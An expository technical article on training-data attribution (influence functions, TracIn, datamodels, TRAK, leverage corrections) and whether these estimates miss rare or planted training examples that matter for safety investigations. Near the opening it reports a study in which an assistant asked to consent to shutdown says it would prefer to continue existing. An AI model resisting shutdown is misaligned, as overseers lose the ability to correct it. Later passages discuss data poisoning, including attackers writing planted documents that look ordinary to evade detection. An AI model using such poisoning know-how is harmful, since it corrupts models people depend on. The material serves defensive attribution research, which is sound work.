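# Do cheap estimates of training-data influence fail on the rare examples that matter for safety?

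## What influence estimates measure and what counts as a rare example

Training-data attribution is the task of estimating how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour of a machine-learning model. A typical user is an investigator who has seen a language model give a harmful answer, called the query, and wants to find the documents that led to it. These may be a handful among hundreds of millions, and the finished model contains no record of them. It contains only parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and every document shifted those numbers a little during training.

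Grosse, Bae and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied such a case in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). A user told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked it to consent to a shutdown, and the assistant answered that it would prefer to continue existing. The researchers ranked passages of training text by their estimated influence on that answer. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage came from a science-fiction novel in which a spaceship's crew prepare to leave its computer, Hal, behind, and the second described a man close to death in a desert. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages mostly just shared words with the query, and one of them was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. The large model's list suggests an explanation for the answer, but it rests on estimates, covers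 only a fraction of the training text, and concerns the model before the fine-tuning that turned it into an assistant.

### The effect of leaving data out

The plainest test of whether a document contributed is to train a second model without it and compare. Write $z_1,\dots,z_n$ for the training examples, $\theta$ for the parameters, and $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on an example, a number that is high when the model predicts the example badly. Training searches for parameters $\hat\theta$ that make the average loss small. Let $f(q,\theta)$ measure the behaviour of interest on the query $q$. Researchers often use the loss on the query itself, so that a low value means the model readily produces the answer. The leave-one-out effect of example $i$ is

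$$\Delta_i = f(q,\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(q,\hat\theta),$$

where $\hat\theta_{-i}$ stands for the parameters after retraining without $z_i$. If $f$ is the query's loss, a positive $\Delta_i$ means that the harmful answer becomes less likely once the example is gone.

The group effect is the same comparison for a whole set $S$ of examples:

$$\Delta_S = f(q,\hat\theta_{-S}) - f(q,\hat\theta).$$

The effect of removing a group of examples need not equal the sum of the individual effects. Suppose two documents teach the same fact and either one is enough. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both leave-one-out effects are zero, but removing both erases the fact. Such redundancy is common. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of the field, found that the effect of a set of related examples is generally larger than the sum of their individual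 effects.

Computing every leave-one-out effect takes at least $n+1$ training runs, which is infeasible for a large language model. Two runs on identical data give somewhat different models, because training starts from random parameters and processes the data in random order. Separating one document's effect from this noise therefore requires repeating each comparison, and halving the error takes about four times as many runs.

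### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into deep learning. Instead of deleting an example outright, one changes its weight by a small amount $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n L(z_j,\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z_i,\theta).$$

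Setting $\epsilon=0$ gives ordinary training, and setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ removes the example, because the extra term cancels its share of the average. The task is then to find how the optimum moves as $\epsilon$ changes.

At an optimum the slope of the total loss is zero. The slope is a gradient, written $\nabla$: a list with one entry per parameter, giving the change in loss when that parameter rises slightly. Hence

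$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\nabla L(z_j,\hat\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta(\epsilon))=0.$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon=0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply the loss bends upward as the parameters move away from the optimum in any given direction. Multiplying by the step $-1/n$, and then by the gradient of $f$ to convert a change in parameters into a change in behaviour, gives the estimate:

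$$\Delta_i\approx\frac1n\,\nabla f(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

An example gets a high score if its gradient lines up with the query's gradient after a correction for curvature. Koh and Liang describe this correction as the "resistance" of the other training points. The loss curves sharply in directions that many examples constrain, so one example can move the parameters very little there. The same gradient moves them much farther in a direction that few other examples constrain.

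A one-parameter model shows how well the formula works and where its error comes from. The model fits a single value $\theta$ to $n$ numbers, and the loss on each number is half its squared distance from $\theta$. The best $\theta$ is the mean $m$, the Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the number $x_i$ is $m-x_i$. The formula predicts that removing $x_i$ shifts the mean by $(m-x_i)/n$, but the exact shift is $(m-x_i)/(n-1)$. The estimate is 0.1% too small for a thousand numbers and half the true value for two. The error arises because the Hessian still includes the removed example's curvature.

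The derivation assumes a smooth loss and a unique optimum that training has reached. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, meets these conditions. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, took the 500 images with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified test image, and retrained without each in turn. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. Neural networks violate the conditions because their loss has many low points and engineers usually stop training before reaching any of them, so the Hessian may not have a usable inverse. The Hessian is also very large, with $p^2$ entries for $p$ parameters, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations.

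Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, describe the usual fixes. Practitioners replace $H$ with a better-behaved approximation, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, and add a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction (damping). They also avoid forming the matrix and compute only its product with the query's gradient. They must still compute one gradient for every candidate training example.

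Damping reduces the estimated influence of some examples more than others. With $\lambda=0.01$, it removes about one per cent of the estimated influence along a direction of curvature 1, but about ninety per cent along a direction of curvature 0.001. Few examples constrain the low-curvature directions, so damping can reduce the estimate most for an example unlike any other in the training data.

### TracIn, datamodels and later methods

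TracIn dispenses with the Hessian and follows the training run instead. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a single training step. If the model updates on example $z$ with step size $\eta$, the parameters move by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$, and to first order the loss on the query falls by $\eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta)$. Adding up these reductions over all the steps that used $z$ gives the example's share of what the model learned about the query. Replaying every step is impractical, so the working version uses a few saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints:

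$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{k}\eta_k\,\nabla L(z,\theta_k)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_k).$$

This method works even if the model has not converged or reached an optimum. It requires a gradient for each example at each checkpoint, small training steps, and plain gradient descent. Most large models instead use optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. On a small digit classifier, the first-order formula's estimates had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss at each step. The checkpoints are a weaker part of the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review of interpretability research, warns that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

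TracIn also differs from an influence function in that it divides up the learning from one training run among the examples, without estimating the effect of removing any of them. Two copies of a document therefore both receive credit, even if either would have been enough. Garima and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since deleting one of several copies would probably have no effect even though the copies together matter.

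A datamodel takes the opposite route and retrains many times. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained networks on random subsets $S'$ of the data, recorded each network's output on the query, and fitted a linear regression that predicts the output from a list of which examples were present:

$$f(q;S')\approx w_0+\sum_{i\in S'}w_i.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of example $i$. The fit includes a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, because a query is expected to depend on relatively few examples. The experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images, used 300,000 networks, each trained on a random half of the set. Predictions for new random halves had a correlation above 0.99 with the true outputs. Each network trains in seconds, so training all of them would take about a week at the reported speed of 40,000 networks a day on a machine with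 eight processors, but nobody can train a large language model that many times.

Datamodels assume only that the effects of training examples add up, and don't need gradients or a model trained to an optimum. However, they describe the average result of a training procedure rather than the particular model being investigated. Training on random halves of the data also gives little information about removing every copy of a repeated example. If a document occurs ten times, a random half omits all ten copies about once in a thousand draws. If it occurs 250 times, that never happens in practice, so the regression has no data on how the model behaves without the document.

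Most later methods try to approach the accuracy of retraining while using only as much compute as a gradient method. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced TRAK, which treats the network as a linear model whose inputs are the network's own gradients, compresses those gradients with random projections, and averages the scores over several networks trained on random subsets. In their tests, it reached accuracy similar to that of datamodels with roughly a hundredth of the compute. TRAK assumes that the linear approximation holds near the trained parameters, and it omits a correction for leverage that had little effect on the estimates they examined.

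EK-FAC approximates the Hessian one layer at a time, ignoring interactions between layers, and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices. This made influence functions feasible for the 52-billion-parameter model in the shutdown case. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested EK-FAC on a small language model and found it the best compromise between accuracy and computation. Arnoldi iteration, an alternative, gave poor estimates and needed about 120 times as much computation per comparison.

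TrackStar, from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), estimates curvature from compressed gradients in a single pass over the data. The compute it needs grows in proportion to the size of the model and of the dataset, and it scored all 365 million training passages for a model with 8 billion parameters. It also rescales gradients to equal length so that outliers do not dominate the ranking.

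Unrolling differentiates the final parameters through every training step. It assumes neither convergence nor a unique optimum, but exact unrolling requires storing the whole run. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, Bae, Lin and colleagues cut the run into a few segments and summarise each by its average gradient and curvature. Their analysis also partly justifies damping. A run that stops early makes little progress in directions of low curvature, so an example's true influence there is smaller than the undamped formula implies, and a damping constant of the right size approximates this reduction. Like an influence function, the estimate is still a first derivative with respect to an example's weight.

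### Five meanings of "rare"

The question whether such estimates fail on rare examples has no single answer partly because "rare" runs together five properties.

- An example is infrequent if few others in the corpus have the same content. This is a matter of counting.
- It is atypical if it does not fit the pattern of the rest, so that models trained on other samples of the data tend to predict it badly.
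- It has high leverage if it largely determines the model's own fit at that example. Leverage runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 a regression line passes exactly through the point, whatever its value.
- It is memorized if the model gets it right only when that example was in the training set.
- It is planted if someone put it there to cause a chosen behaviour. A planted example of this kind is also called poisoned.

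Whether an example is infrequent or planted depends on the corpus and its history, while its leverage and whether it is memorized also depend on the model. One network can memorize a document that another does not.

If an attacker plants 250 identical documents in a corpus of 365 million, only about one document in 1.5 million is planted. The planted documents are infrequent, but they are also redundant. Deleting one copy leaves 249, so the model's behaviour hardly changes. No single copy counts as memorized, because the model would reproduce the text without it. Each copy also has low leverage, since in a linear regression each of $k$ identical examples has leverage of at most $1/k$, which is 0.004 here. The leave-one-out effect of each document can therefore be close to zero even though the group produces the entire behaviour.

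A photograph of a cat labeled "dog" has common content but an atypical label, and a large network will often memorize it. In a linear regression, however, leverage depends on the inputs and not on the label, so the photograph has the same leverage as it would with the right label. Conversely, a data point that is far from all the others, but exactly on the line fitted to them, has high leverage but is not memorized, since the model would have predicted it correctly without seeing it.

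Similarly, a document that states a fact can be unique in the corpus and still make no difference to the model. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models recall some facts even where researchers found no training text linking the two things involved. The proposed explanations are that some answers are easy to guess and that models carry over knowledge from related facts. Planted documents can also be typical of the corpus, because an attacker who expects investigators to look for outliers has good reason to write documents that look ordinary.

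### Three ways to fail

An estimate can have the wrong size, such as 0.1 when removing the document would actually change the query's loss by 0.5. In the example of the mean, every estimate was too small by the same factor, so the order of the examples was still correct. Influence functions for groups often behave roughly this way. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that adding up individual estimates tends to understate the effect of removing a coherent group, but the sums still rank groups fairly well. People need the correct size to predict what a model will do after its data have been cleaned, but they can often find suspect documents without it.

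A wrong ranking is more serious for that search, because the responsible documents then sit below irrelevant ones and nobody reads them. One known cause is what Hammoudeh and Lowd call the low-loss penalty. In a standard two-class classifier, an example's gradient is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. That factor is 0.001 when the probability is 99.9 per cent and 0.5 when it is 50 per cent, which puts the confidently fitted example at a 500-fold disadvantage before the estimate accounts for curvature. TracIn can partly avoid this by using checkpoints from early in training, before the model had fitted the example.

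Rescaling every gradient to the same length removes the penalty more directly, but it also discards some information. Koh and Liang found that dropping the loss factor from the formula for their digit classifier made them overestimate the influence of many training images. The size of an example's gradient does affect training, but in a network that fits nearly all its training examples, it may be a poor guide to what would have happened without the example.

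Both of these are forms of approximation error, the gap between an estimate and the exact quantity it approximates. Better mathematics or more computing can reduce this error. Neither helps with a specification mismatch, in which a method measures, perhaps exactly, a different quantity from the one the investigator needs. For example, the leave-one-out effects of the 250 copies can be exactly correct and still not help the investigator.

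In neural networks, influence functions seem to estimate something other than the effect of retraining without an example. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) traced the disagreement to five sources. Hammoudeh and Lowd, summarizing the paper, name three as the most important: the formula describes a model that continues from its trained parameters, whereas true retraining starts afresh; damping keeps the model near those parameters; and the original training had not converged. The other two are the first-order approximation and numerical error in solving for the inverse Hessian. On this account, the formula is closer to the proximal Bregman response function, which is roughly the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's other predictions unchanged. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this function but left open how well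 it reflects the training phenomena they wanted to understand.

The choice of $f$ can also produce a mismatch. The loss on a harmful answer depends on its topic, style and language. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work in which estimating influence on the loss turned up documents related to generic concepts in the query, while using a measurement of the specific trait recovered the trait's sources more directly. An investigator who wants to know why a model gave dangerous instructions may instead get documents that explain their format, such as the use of numbered steps.

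### Two opposite expectations

One expectation is that these estimates will fail on the individual examples that matter most. A first-order estimate extrapolates linearly from the trained model, which works well when removing an example hardly changes the model. When removal changes the model a lot, the curvature changes too, and the Hessian in the formula still includes the removed example's contribution. Damping and the low-loss penalty can also make the estimates worse for these examples. A network that has memorized an example fits it with very little loss, so the example's gradient is close to zero by the end of training, even though the network would get the example wrong without it.

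The other expectation is that rare examples are the easiest to trace. Grosse and colleagues found that the influence on a typical output was spread over many passages, while Hammoudeh and Lowd note that in large models only predictions in the tails of the data depend heavily on single examples. In the tails, an example's effect is large enough to stand out from the noise of retraining, and few other documents have effects of similar size. The inverse Hessian should also help, because it raises the score of an example whose gradient points in a direction that the rest of the data constrain little.

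The original tests of TracIn provide some support for the optimistic view. Garima and colleagues changed the labels of a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, then ranked all the images by their influence on themselves. More than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images appeared in the first fifth of the list, compared with less than half when the ranking used influence functions computed on the network's last layer. However, the test was favourable because the mislabelled images, though atypical, were common, and because finding odd examples is easier than finding which training examples caused a model's output on a separate query.

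The two expectations can both hold, since the first is mainly about the size of the estimates and the second about their order. A lone example can receive an estimate five times too small and still rank first if everything else has a much smaller effect. The expectations conflict when the error grows with the example's importance, because the most influential documents are then underestimated the most and may rank below ordinary ones. The optimistic argument also depends on few documents having similar effects, which is not true of 250 identical copies, where any copy could be credited with the same effect.

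## A single high-leverage point in a regression

In linear regression, we can check exactly whether the error in an influence estimate grows with the importance of the example. The influence function underestimates the true effect of removing a point by a factor that depends only on the point's leverage.

### The missing factor

A linear regression predicts a target $y_i$ from a list of features $x_i$ as $x_i^\top\theta$. Let the loss on each example be half the squared error, and add a ridge penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, which discourages large parameters. Working with the total loss instead of the average keeps factors of $n$ out of the formulas. The Hessian is then

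$$H=\sum_{j=1}^n x_jx_j^\top+\lambda I,$$

and the gradient for example $i$ is $-e_ix_i$, where the residual $e_i=y_i-x_i^\top\hat\theta$ is the part of the target that the fitted model misses. According to the influence function, removing the example changes the parameters by $-H^{-1}x_ie_i$.

For the exact change, start from the fact that all the gradients, including the penalty's, add up to zero at the optimum. Deleting example $i$ leaves a total gradient of $e_ix_i$ and a Hessian of $H-x_ix_i^\top$. The remaining loss is still quadratic. On a quadratic, a single Newton step (multiply the gradient by the inverse Hessian and move the opposite way) lands exactly on the minimum:

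$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta=-(H-x_ix_i^\top)^{-1}x_ie_i.$$

Now write $h_i=x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$ and multiply $H^{-1}x_i$ by the reduced Hessian:

$$(H-x_ix_i^\top)H^{-1}x_i=x_i-h_ix_i=(1-h_i)\,x_i.$$

Hence $(H-x_ix_i^\top)^{-1}x_i=H^{-1}x_i/(1-h_i)$, and

$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta=-\frac{H^{-1}x_ie_i}{1-h_i}.$$

This is the influence-function estimate divided by $1-h_i$. The estimate has the right direction but is too short.

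The point's leverage, $h_i$, is how much the model's prediction at that point would rise if its target rose by 1. Leverages add up to at most the number of features $d$, so their average is at most $d/n$. Taking the mean of $n$ numbers is a regression with a single constant feature, where every leverage is $1/n$. The estimate is 90 per cent of the true size at leverage 0.1, 50 per cent at 0.5, and 1 per cent at 0.99.

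The error arises because the influence function uses the residual after training. A model trained without example $i$ would miss that example's target by $e_i/(1-h_i)$, but training on the example reduces the miss to $e_i$. *TICDA* (2026), a method for tracing a model's predictions on tabular data to the examples in its prompt, uses the same formula to decide when first-order scores are accurate. They are accurate when examples far outnumber dimensions, but inaccurate when there are fewer examples than dimensions, because leverages then approach one.

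### A worked example

This example is a ridge regression with a penalty of 0.01. Fifty ordinary points have only feature A, with value 1. Half of them have target 1 and half have target −1, so the fitted parameter for A is 0 and the prediction for each point is off by 1. One rare point has only feature B, with value 1 and target 1. The query has both features.

B's parameter has only the rare point to fit and a weak penalty, so its best value is 1/1.01, or 0.990, which is also the prediction for the query. Removing the rare point sends B's parameter to 0 and lowers the prediction by 0.990. The influence function estimates a drop of 0.0098, because it divides the rare point's residual of 0.0099 by the curvature of 1.01. For an ordinary point with target 1, it divides a residual of 1 by a curvature of 50.01 and estimates an effect of 0.0200. The true effect is 1/49.01, or 0.0204.

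| Point removed | Residual | Leverage | Estimated drop in prediction | Estimate divided by (1 − h) | True drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.0099 | 0.9901 | 0.0098 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Ordinary, target 1 | 1 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.0204 | 0.0204 |

The rare point ranks last of the 51 points by the size of its estimated effect, although its true effect is nearly 49 times that of any other point. Dividing each estimate by $1-h$ corrects both the sizes and the order.

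Whether the estimates rank the points in the wrong order depends on the query and the penalty. If the query had only feature B, every ordinary point would have an effect of exactly zero, and the rare point would rank first even though its estimate is a hundred times too small. For the original query, the rare point's estimate is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)^2$ and an ordinary point's is $1/(50+\lambda)$, so the rare point ranks first only when $\lambda$ is above $1/48$, or about 0.021. At $\lambda=0.1$ it ranks first with an estimate of 0.083, which is eleven times smaller than its true effect of 0.909. As the penalty approaches zero, the rare point's estimate approaches zero while its true effect approaches 1.

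The error is even larger when the behaviour of interest is a loss. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) covers the case where the query is the removed example and $f$ is its squared error. The influence estimate is $2e^2h$, which for the rare point is 0.0002, while the true increase in loss is 0.9999. Dividing by $1-h$ raises the estimate only to 0.02, because the loss curves upward as the prediction moves away from the target. Correcting the parameters first and then computing the loss from them fixes this.

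### Logistic regression

Statisticians have used the correction for decades. Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, warned that logistic regression is extremely sensitive to outlying responses and to extreme points among the inputs, and offered measures for spotting them that cost almost nothing once the model is fitted. Refitting a logistic regression without each point would be expensive, because each fit takes many iterations. As Rodríguez explains in notes on these models, Pregibon showed that the formula from linear regression can replace the refit. The leverage becomes

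$$h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The result is one Newton step, which is no longer exact, because the curvature $p(1-p)$ changes as the parameters move.

Refitting the worked example as a logistic regression, with targets of 1 and −1 as the two classes, gives a milder failure. Removing the rare point lowers the query's log-odds by 3.36. The influence function estimates 0.79, about a quarter of the actual change. The Newton step is exact in this case. The influence estimate for an ordinary point is 0.04, so the rare point ranks first. The failure is milder because the model fits the rare point confidently, which shrinks both the point's gradient and the curvature in direction B. The influence function divides the gradient by the curvature, so most of the shrinkage cancels.

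Damping can undo the cancellation. Adding 1 to the curvature in every direction (about 0.02 on the per-example scale) cuts the rare point's estimate to 0.032 and the ordinary point's only to 0.037, so the rare point is again wrongly ranked below the ordinary one. Adding damping to make the Hessian invertible may therefore cause a ranking error that logistic regression would otherwise have avoided.

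Even with the leverage correction, one-step estimates have a reputation for being too small when a point's influence is large. Breheny's lecture notes on regression describe them as usually pretty good, but say they may be quite different from the true value when a single point has a very large influence. *Influence Measures for GLM Logit*, part of the documentation for the statistics package statsmodels, says they underestimate large changes but still clearly show which observations are influential.

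### Removing groups

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested how far this reassurance extends to groups of examples. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including hospital records, emails and handwritten digits, then retrained them without groups that made up 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training data, removing one group at a time. They tried to make the influence function fail by choosing groups whose members shared a feature, lay close together, or all had high influence on one test point. For most datasets, they tested 1,700 groups.

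The estimates were often far too small, but their rank correlation with the actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. In a separate test on naturally occurring groups, each consisting of the sentences written by one of 380 crowdworkers, the rank correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86. The number of sentences a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence.

These results are limited evidence about a single rare example because they are for groups of examples. The smallest group had four or five members in the smallest dataset, which had 1,800 images, and more than a hundred in the digit dataset. In the main experiment, some of the agreement between estimates and effects may also come from group size, since both tend to be larger for large groups.

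Koh and colleagues also proved that the good ranking is not guaranteed. They split the error into two gaps, one between the influence function and a Newton step for the whole group, and one between that Newton step and true retraining. The second gap vanishes for quadratic losses and was small on most of their data, so nearly all the error came from ignoring the change in the Hessian. For groups, that change can alter the direction of the estimate as well as its length. With 120 artificial points in 60 dimensions and a query chosen to produce errors, the estimates for some pairs of points had the wrong sign. Another counterexample resembles the worked example above, with points on two perpendicular axes and a query at (1, 1). There, a low estimate does not guarantee a low effect.

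They left open why real data behaved so much better than the theory required.

### Newton steps and rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) argue in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that if every example has about the same leverage, all the estimates are too small by about the same factor, as in the example of the mean, so their order is right. The order becomes unreliable when leverages differ widely, as in a dataset with a few rare examples among many ordinary ones.

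The rescaled influence function is a compromise between the ordinary influence function and the Newton step. A Newton step for a whole group is accurate, but every new group requires inverting a new Hessian. The effects of individual examples also no longer add up to the effect of the group, so the most influential group can't be found by picking the examples with the highest scores. A rescaled influence function computes the Newton step for each example separately and adds up the results. In linear and logistic regression, this only requires dividing each ordinary influence estimate by $1-h_i$, and the extra running time was negligible in the paper's experiments.

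The experiments used logistic regression on fixed features, mostly produced by pretrained neural networks. The last column of the table gives the highest average leverage each dataset allows, which is the smaller of $d/n$ and 1.

| Task | Examples | Features | Ceiling on average leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural or artificial sound | 1,600 | 512 | 0.32 |
| Cat or dog | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 |
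| Truck or automobile | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 |
| Dog or fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1 |
| Spam or legitimate email | 4,137 | 3,294 | 0.80 |
| Positive or negative film review | 40,000 | 512 | 0.01 |

On the first five tasks, Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training data and refitted the model each time. They removed clusters, random sets and sets with high estimated influence. The rescaled estimates mostly matched the true effects on test predictions, test loss and the loss on the whole training set (including the removed examples), while the ordinary estimates were usually too small. On the sound dataset, however, even the rescaled estimates had visible errors.

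On the cat and dog images, the ordinary influence function also ranked the groups in the wrong order. The relation between its estimates and the true effects depended on how the groups were chosen, so a group with a higher estimate could have a smaller effect. Average leverage there is at most only 0.21, which suggests that a low average does little to prevent such errors if some groups have much more leverage than others.

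They varied the number of film reviews. With many more reviews than features, the two estimates nearly agreed. With fewer reviews, the ordinary estimate got worse, while the rescaled one stayed accurate until the smallest samples, where it also began to err. On the dog and fish images, they varied the ridge penalty instead, and the ordinary influence function was accurate only when the penalty was strong. A strong penalty supplies most of the curvature, so removing examples hardly changes the Hessian.

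Rubinstein and Hopkins's last experiment is their closest to a safety investigation. They poisoned the training set with a mislabelled test image, such as an automobile labelled as a truck, to flip the model's prediction for that image. They then estimated how much removing the planted image would change the model's output for the same picture. The rescaled estimates were close to the true change, and the ordinary ones were too small. However, they compared only the sizes of the changes and did not report where the planted image ranked among the other training images. They also tested the model on the same image they had planted, which makes the search much easier than when an investigator has only a harmful output. They do not expect their method to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

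Their theorem gives conditions under which adding up separate corrections comes close to a Newton step for the whole group. It assumes convex losses, leverages of at most $1-1/C_R$ for some constant $C_R$, and limited overlap between any two examples. In linear regression, the overlap between examples $i$ and $j$ is $|x_i^\top H^{-1}x_j|$, which is how far the prediction at one point moves per unit change in the other's target. If the largest overlap is $\delta$, the guarantee covers groups of up to $1/(2\delta C_R)$ examples, and the error bound grows with the square of the group's size. Copies of one rare point overlap heavily, so the method can fail on them, which matters for poisoned documents.

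For random data with about as many examples as features, the theorem covers groups of up to roughly $n/\sqrt d$ examples, while an earlier guarantee for ordinary influence functions covers only about $n/d^2$. With 9,600 examples and 2,048 features, the theorem's limit is about 200 examples and the earlier one is less than one, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem is much weaker when even one point has very high leverage. In the worked example, $C_R$ is 101 and $\delta$ is 0.02, so the guarantee does not cover removing even one point, although the corrected formula is exact for that removal.

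### The leverage correction in TRAK

TRAK starts from Pregibon's formula and uses the network's compressed gradients as the features. Park and colleagues then leave out both the divisor $1-h$ and the weights $p(1-p)$ in the Hessian, because neither made much difference to their results. What remains for a query with compressed gradient $\phi(q)$ is

$$\phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

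where $\Phi$ stacks the compressed gradients $\phi_i$ of the training examples.

Park and colleagues' main test could easily have missed an effect on rare examples. It used the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. They averaged this score over 2,000 randomly chosen test examples for each dataset, and an error confined to a few high-leverage examples would barely change that average.

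In the logistic version of the worked example, the omissions can reverse the order of the rare and ordinary points. With the ridge penalty lowered to 0.001, the full influence function gives 0.84 for the rare point and 0.04 for an ordinary point, while the simplified formula gives 0.005 and 0.010. Without the weights, the low curvature in direction B no longer offsets the rare point's small gradient.

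Another part of TRAK corrects most of this problem. It averages $1-p_i$ over several models trained on random subsets, and does so for every training example, including those a given model was not trained on. If each subset is a random half, about half of the models are trained without the rare point and give its label a probability of 0.5. The average of $1-p_i$ then rises from 0.005 to about 0.25, and the rare point ranks far above the ordinary ones. Park and colleagues introduced the random subsets to deal with duplicated examples, but the subsets also show how badly a model does on an example it was not trained on, which the influence function does not measure. An investigator with a single finished language model and no money to train others does not have this information.

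Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analysed TRAK's approximations one at a time, with the leverage divisor restored. Pregibon's one-step formula added a negligible error. Treating the network as linear caused an error as large as the influence itself, so the sizes of the estimates are unreliable and the exact ranking of examples can change. The gap between strongly and weakly influential examples remained, because both kinds of score kept their order of magnitude.

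Compressing the gradients can close that gap. If the compression keeps $k$ of $d$ dimensions, it shrinks the score of a training example identical to the query to about $k/d$ of its original value, but the scores of unrelated examples only to about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of theirs. Tong and colleagues simulated a classifier with 200 parameters and divided the 5th percentile of the strong influences by the 95th percentile of the weak ones. The ratio was 1.66 for true retraining and 1.49 for the one-step formula without compression. It fell to 1.11 when the compression kept half of the dimensions, 0.89 for a quarter and 0.42 for a tenth. When the ratio is below 1, some unrelated examples score higher than some training examples that are identical to the query.

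The finding that TRAK separates strong from weak influences does not apply to the rare point in the worked example. The analysis behind it requires more examples than parameters, limits the length of every gradient, and assumes that the data as a whole constrain every direction well. Together, these assumptions force every example's leverage towards zero as the dataset grows. A direction that only one example constrains violates them, and the divisor then has a substantial effect.

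### What carries over to deep networks

The same mechanism should apply to neural networks. If a network behaves roughly like a linear model near its trained parameters, with gradients as features, then an example has high leverage when its gradient points in a direction that other examples' gradients don't. Training shrinks that example's residual, so an estimate of its influence computed after training will tend to be too small.

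Leverage is less useful for identifying rare examples in a large network. When there are more parameters than examples, no penalty, and linearly independent gradients, the linear model can fit every target exactly. Every example then has leverage 1 and a residual of 0, so the corrected formula becomes zero divided by zero. Leverage differs between examples only when the calculation includes a penalty or damping, and the differences depend on its strength.

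The correction is also most sensitive to error where it is largest. Estimating a leverage of 0.99 as 0.98 halves the corrected score, and approximate Hessians for language models can easily introduce errors of that size. The divisor is a single number only when an example adds curvature in one direction. A document adds curvature in many directions because it contains many tokens, each with many possible continuations. Its divisor is therefore a matrix, and leaving it out can give the estimate the wrong sign, as it did for Koh and colleagues' pairs of points.

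Removing the rare point from the regression leaves features A and B unchanged. A neural network learns its features, so removing a training example can change them, which can change the effect of every other example. Koh and colleagues left neural networks as an open question, and Rubinstein and Hopkins tested only logistic regression with fixed features. Measuring the effect on learned features requires retraining whole networks.

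## Memorized images in neural networks

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) retrained whole networks to find which training examples they had memorized and how much each one affected their answers on other inputs. They used three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.2 million photographs).

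### Measuring memorization by retraining

Write $A(S)$ for the networks that a training procedure $A$ produces from a dataset $S$. They differ from run to run because training is random. The memorization score of an image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S_{-i})}[h(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $S_{-i}$ is the dataset without that image. A score near 1 means that networks almost always get the image right if they trained on it and almost never otherwise. A score near 0 usually means that the other images already teach a network enough to get this one right.

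The influence of the same image on a test image $x'$ with label $y'$ is

$$\mathrm{infl}(i,x')=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x')=y']-\Pr_{h\sim A(S_{-i})}[h(x')=y'].$$

Memorization is therefore an image's influence on itself. Apart from their sign, both scores are leave-one-out effects averaged over many training runs, where $f$ indicates whether the network's answer is right. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) calls the memorization score counterfactual memorization, and the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes an extension of it to text.

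*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) objects that the score measures whether a network can classify an image without having seen it. A network might store the details of an ordinary image, yet the image's score would still be near zero. This is hardly a drawback for attribution, because an investigator wants to know what would have happened without the example.

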